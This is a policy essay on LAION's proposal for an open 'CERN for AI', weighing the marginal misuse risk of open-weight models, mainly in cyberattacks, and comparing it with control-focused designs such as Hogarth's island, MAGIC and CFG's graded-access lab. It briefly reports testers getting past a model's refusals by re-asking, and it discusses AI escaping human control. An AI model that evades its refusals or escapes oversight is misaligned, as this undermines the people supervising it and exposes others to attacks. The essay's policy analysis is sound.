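Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible, but argue that the mere possibility of misuse proves little, since people can also misuse search engines, Photoshop and closed models. They propose assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. This means naming a threat, establishing how large it is without open models and what defences exist, looking for evidence of added harm, asking how hard new defences would be, and stating the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier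 studies they examined left out part of this analysis.

In early 2024, they judged the added risk of attackers using open models to find security holes in software to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models can be trained to depict a particular person, some run on a phone, and existing defences are weak. So the premise had already failed in one area by 2024. Their judgement on software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not shift the balance much towards attackers.

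Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with that model and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

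In October, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two studies used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* also reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This finding complicates the comparison with open-source software, because publishing the fix helps attackers.

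These estimates of the lag depend on the method. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models* on the forum LessWrong, DeepSeek V4-Pro was estimated to be either five months or eight to nine months behind closed models, depending on which of them were considered equivalent to it.

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But it said that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

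Both camps can cite this report. It fits the view that open models have added little to what attackers can do, and it shows that criminals also get access to closed models, through illegal resellers. But speed and cost are part of the marginal risk too, and a company can close a reseller's account, while nobody can shut off a downloaded model. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replied that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

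Schuhmann's defence of openness rests on the belief that most people mean well. Schuhmann told Smith that AI models are "more like a magic wand" than a weapon, and that some people will use them for harm but far more will use them for protection. Schuhmann's precedent was computer viruses, which people in the 1990s feared would overwhelm the internet. In Schuhmann's account, the internet survived because most users wanted to keep it safe.

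The comparison works for harms that are limited and repairable, but it applies poorly to harms so large that one person could affect everyone. If one user in a million is malicious, the others' benefits outweigh the damage only if that user does less than about a million times as much harm as an ordinary user does good. Spam is well below that threshold, but a deliberately released pandemic would exceed it. Protection against computer viruses also depends on software companies sending patches to users, and the publisher of an open model cannot patch copies it doesn't control.

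Some commenters on openPetition were thinking of the extreme cases. One asked whether every person should have an intelligence at home that could help design something lethal, and whether anyone knew how to steer a superintelligent system. Another cited a survey by the research group AI Impacts to say that half of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, though the figure describes only those who answered the survey. Schuhmann's own example of a risk worth weighing was a 0.001 percent chance of disaster, ten thousand times smaller. His number concerns a single release and the survey's concerns the whole technology, but much of the disagreement is over which is nearer the truth. The marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues cannot settle it, because it explicitly excludes scenarios of AI taking over.

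The premise therefore fails as a general rule. It is plausible for models whose abilities are already common, but less plausible the further a model goes beyond what people can get elsewhere. A facility built to match the leading companies would be releasing these more advanced models.

### Premise 4: would a slowdown drive research into secrecy?

LAION objected to the pause letter on the grounds that states and companies would continue in secret while public researchers made no progress. Schuhmann told Smith that slowing AI by law was "a lost battle", and that firms like OpenAI would continue their research even if they could not release the results.

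Large training runs are hard to hide, though, because they need so many chips and so much power. A GPT-4-sized run that would occupy JUWELS for sixteen months would take about two months on the same number of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, so a ban on such models would have become harder to police, as LAION feared. But those chips would still need about four years to match the training of Grok 4, so a secret project could reproduce older models with fairly little computing power but would have much more trouble keeping up with the newest ones.

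The petition's weakest premise is that a six-month pause would cause secret work. The laboratories did not pause, so nobody knows how much it would have caused. Secrecy grew anyway, and competition is enough to explain it. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 before LAION wrote the petition, and Raschka notes that laboratories may reach high scores with private models before the public sees them. A pause on training stronger models would also have left researchers free to study the existing ones.

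### Premise 5: should states build and release the models?

Even if the first four premises were true, states could respond in other ways. They could regulate companies, force them to admit auditors, or pay for research that does not depend on large language models. The last option fits the objection, in the openPetition comment signed Thomas Dietterich, that the petition oversold one approach. LAION could answer that the facility's machines can also run other experiments, although Jitsev wanted giant joint projects to have priority.

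A public body can also build models without releasing them. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue for "public AI", models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. A state that builds models gains practical knowledge it can use to regulate others. This partly answers the objection that regulation would be enough. But they treat public AI as an alternative to open-source AI. A public body could offer a model as a service, as a library offers books, and publish statistics about it without publishing all the weights. They accept that full transparency sometimes conflicts with safety. They also warn that a public model must be good enough to compete, or few people will use it.

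Chinese open models have made public funding harder to justify. In 2023 LAION could argue that there would be no open model close to GPT-4 without public money. In December 2026 a small European company can download a model that is about three months behind the best closed one, and no government paid for it. A publicly funded model would have to offer something that Chinese models such as Kimi don't.

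A public facility might offer two things. The first is a supply of models that doesn't depend on decisions made in Beijing or by a company's board. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, recommends that public buyers prefer European open-weight models where these bring clear benefits for sovereignty, but not where closed models remain much better. It also recommends investing in monitoring and defence. The second is training data and code, which the Chinese companies keep private but the Swiss team behind Apertus published. A fully open public model well behind the leading ones could still be useful to science, and releasing it would add little danger.

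## How it differs from international labs that would restrict access

People who want nearly the opposite of LAION's plan also use the name "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four things such a laboratory could do: provide computing time for any large AI project, train frontier models (the most capable of their day), produce public goods such as medical research, or study how to control AI systems. LAION wanted some of each. The best-known rival plans give more weight to control and would keep the strongest models from the public.

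### From Hogarth's island to CFG's graded plan

In April 2023, while LAION was still collecting signatures, the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He imagined an "island", a highly secure laboratory cut off from the internet, where experts could try to build AI that surpasses people. Governments would ban all other attempts, and a system could leave the island for commercial use only after the experts had proved it safe. Hogarth also cited CERN, but while LAION admired the way its members share an expensive machine, he valued a controlled, centralised setting without a profit motive, according to Chatham House's summary.

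*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) develops a similar idea in more detail. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to train models above a set amount of computing. The suggested limit for everyone else is 10²⁴ operations, and cloud companies would have to refuse larger jobs. Member states would track AI chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

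That limit is so low that a machine with 100,000 A100s would reach it in about 22 hours. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the limit and training the fully open Swiss model Apertus took about six times, so MAGIC's rules would have outlawed both. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit over time, as developers learn to use each chip more efficiently.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to rebuild them in forms they could prove safe, moving on to stronger models only if this worked. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Even researchers from member states would see results only after vetting. The members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this, and they concede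 that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. The plan would not stop anyone else from training models. The laboratory would publish its models at first. Once they became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only on the laboratory's own machines.

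*CERN for AI*, an earlier CFG report (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), proposed that open release should end if, for example, there was evidence that the next models could help people design biological weapons. It also proposed two levels of security. The higher level was meant to stop criminal gangs and most routine operations by the best state hackers, but not an operation to which a leading state gave top priority.

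CFG's plan creates a financial conflict of interest. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that selling access to the most restricted models could bring in more than the research programmes cost, and they suggest sharing the surplus among the member countries. The laboratory would earn most from the models it judged too dangerous to give away, and the governments supervising that judgement would also profit.

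More recent proposals try to limit the power of the countries involved. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It compares this with a US-only project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. Its companion essay, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, attributes most of the gains to a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and to checks that keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. It adds that countries outside the project should also benefit, so that they have less reason to steal the model weights or start a race. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is closer to LAION's motive. It urges "bridge powers" to build advanced AI together before they become more dependent on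 others, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

| | LAION's facility | Hogarth's island | MAGIC | CFG's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Open models for science, business and government | Superhuman AI without a profit motive | Safe AGI without a race | Trustworthy general-purpose AI for Europe |
| Who may train frontier models | Anyone | The island only | MAGIC only | Anyone |
| Who receives the weights | Everyone | Nobody, until experts prove a system safe | Nobody by default; members may deploy systems judged safe | Everyone, licensed firms or nobody, depending on the risk |
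| What decides secrecy | Left open | Proof of safety | Secret by default, with vetting before release | Risk, as judged by managers under member states' control |
| What outsiders may do | Use, study, change and copy the models | Use systems proven safe | Use vetted results and train smaller models | Anything from changing a model to only querying it |

Sastry and colleagues describe much the same three ways of sharing a joint project's model as CFG does. Customers in the participating countries could use it through an API, a licensed company or agency in each country could hold the weights, or the project could publish them. They warn that distributing weights securely is extremely difficult, because every licence holder would have to protect them from theft. CFG's laboratory would become more closed as its models grew stronger, whereas Sastry and colleagues suggest that the project could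 publish a model's weights once better models had overtaken it. A public laboratory could follow both rules, which would let it be cautious with new models without keeping old ones secret for ever.

### The petition's own safety laboratories

The petition does not give LAION's proposed safety laboratories the power to hold back a model, although they would have security levels borrowed from biology. Schuhmann and colleagues want the laboratories to study developments that would predictably harm society "according to broad scientific consensus" and to design "timely countermeasures". The results of this research are to be open to "society at large".

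A high-security biology laboratory can publish its papers without releasing the viruses it studies. An AI laboratory could likewise publish its findings and withhold the weights. That would be sensible, but the petition promises open models without making this exception, and it calls the safety laboratories themselves "open-source". If the facility does release the weights, its security levels can only guard against accidents during testing, such as a model getting onto the internet, and not against misuse.

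Findings can be dangerous too. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to omit key details from papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. It dropped its objection the following March, after the papers were revised. Biologists still disagreed about what to publish, despite decades of experience with security levels.

Broad consensus is also hard to reach about a new danger, because when a model first shows an unexpected ability, only a few people at one laboratory have seen it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead puts the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only with credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. If experts are divided, LAION's facility would publish, while a developer following *Beyond the Binary* would wait. LAION did want the laboratories to follow rules made by democratic institutions, so parliaments could still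 require them to wait in such cases, though the petition does not.

### A model that is good at breaking into software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

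To carry out such attacks, a model must be able to find a flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen. The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

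Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. LAION makes the same complaint about closed models in general. But restricted access did allow some outside testing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step simulated attacks.

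If LAION's facility had trained this model and kept the petition's promise, attackers would have got the weights on the same day as defenders. Epoch AI expects that with such wide access, developers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A rule based on consensus would have taken effect too late, since Epoch AI still could not settle how much better the model was at finding flaws in a review published two months after the announcement. On the other hand, every hospital and small software project would have had the same tool as Microsoft without asking permission.

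LAION's safety laboratory could still have published its findings responsibly. For many flaws that developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a digital fingerprint that lets others check later that nobody has altered them, and promised to reveal the details after a fix. The laboratory could have done the same and kept its promise of public results, with a short delay. This approach does not work for a model's weights, because the model can go on finding new flaws after developers have fixed the old ones.

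The model would not leave Hogarth's island, because nobody could prove it safe. MAGIC's staff might never have finished training it, because Hausenloy and colleagues want them to be able to stop a training run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so stopping the run would also have meant giving up a model that is very good at programming. If MAGIC did finish the model, its staff could use it to search the world's software for flaws and warn the developers, who would have more time to fix them because nobody else could legally train a rival model. But MAGIC's members would also jointly own a list of ways to break into every major operating system, which their intelligence services would want to see.

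Like Anthropic, CFG's laboratory would probably have let selected users run the model on its own machines. The main difference is who would select them. Anthropic chose the recipients itself, all eleven launch partners are American, and an organisation left off the list had nobody to appeal to. In CFG's plan, an expert board would advise on deployment and member states would make the final decision, so a rejected European firm could at least complain to its own government. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, as it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the best home for such work in the medium term.

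After six months, in October 2026, Anthropic widened access by introducing three tiers that security professionals can apply for. The available models include Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. By then the head start was probably ending anyway. Epoch AI estimated that month that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. If so, a free model as capable as Mythos Preview was due in October or November.

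### What divides the two camps

LAION's founders worried most about a few companies controlling AI, while Hausenloy and colleagues worry most about AI escaping human control. Anyone who shares the fear of losing control can accept a monopoly, because people may be able to reform a bad institution but could not undo a catastrophe. LAION's best reply is that a monopoly on very powerful AI might be impossible to reform. Sastry and colleagues see advantages in a joint project but warn that in the worst case it could help an oppressive government monopolise the technology. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that a careless American project could harm national security more than the status quo does.

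Forethought's two conditions address both fears, but governments would find the check on dictatorship much harder to enforce than the monopoly, because a country that hosts the computers can seize them even if it has signed an agreement not to. Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival states could build trust by raising their contributions step by step. The more a country puts into the joint project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of the same size. That would help against secret competitors, but it wouldn't stop the host from seizing the computers.

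The two sides have more room to agree on misuse, because testers can measure particular abilities and a laboratory can adjust access according to the results. LAION's supporters could object that whoever controls a staged release may never reach the last stage, especially if restricted models bring in money. Anthropic did widen access to Mythos-class models, but it had a commercial reason to do so and did not publish their weights. Supporters of a closed laboratory would reply that a single theft or early release ends the process. Both objections are sound, and a fixed rule would help with the first. If the laboratory had to publish each model once freely available ones had overtaken it, it could not postpone release indefinitely.

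The camps also disagree about whether citizens could hold a secret monopoly to account. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of a laboratory with closed-off facilities, security clearances and an isolated network. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large organisations can keep secrets. But the project hid the atomic bomb from American voters while spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union. CERN's council, which gives each member state one vote, is a more democratic precedent, but CERN does not produce a weapon that its members could fight over.

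Defenders of a central laboratory can answer that no such council oversees today's AI companies. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that a single project could be both highly secure and transparent. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest ways to do this, including protecting whistleblowers, publishing safety assessments and disclosing what models can do, even during training. None of these requires publishing the weights. They would let citizens judge many of the laboratory's decisions, but outside scientists would still need its permission to check the experiments behind them.
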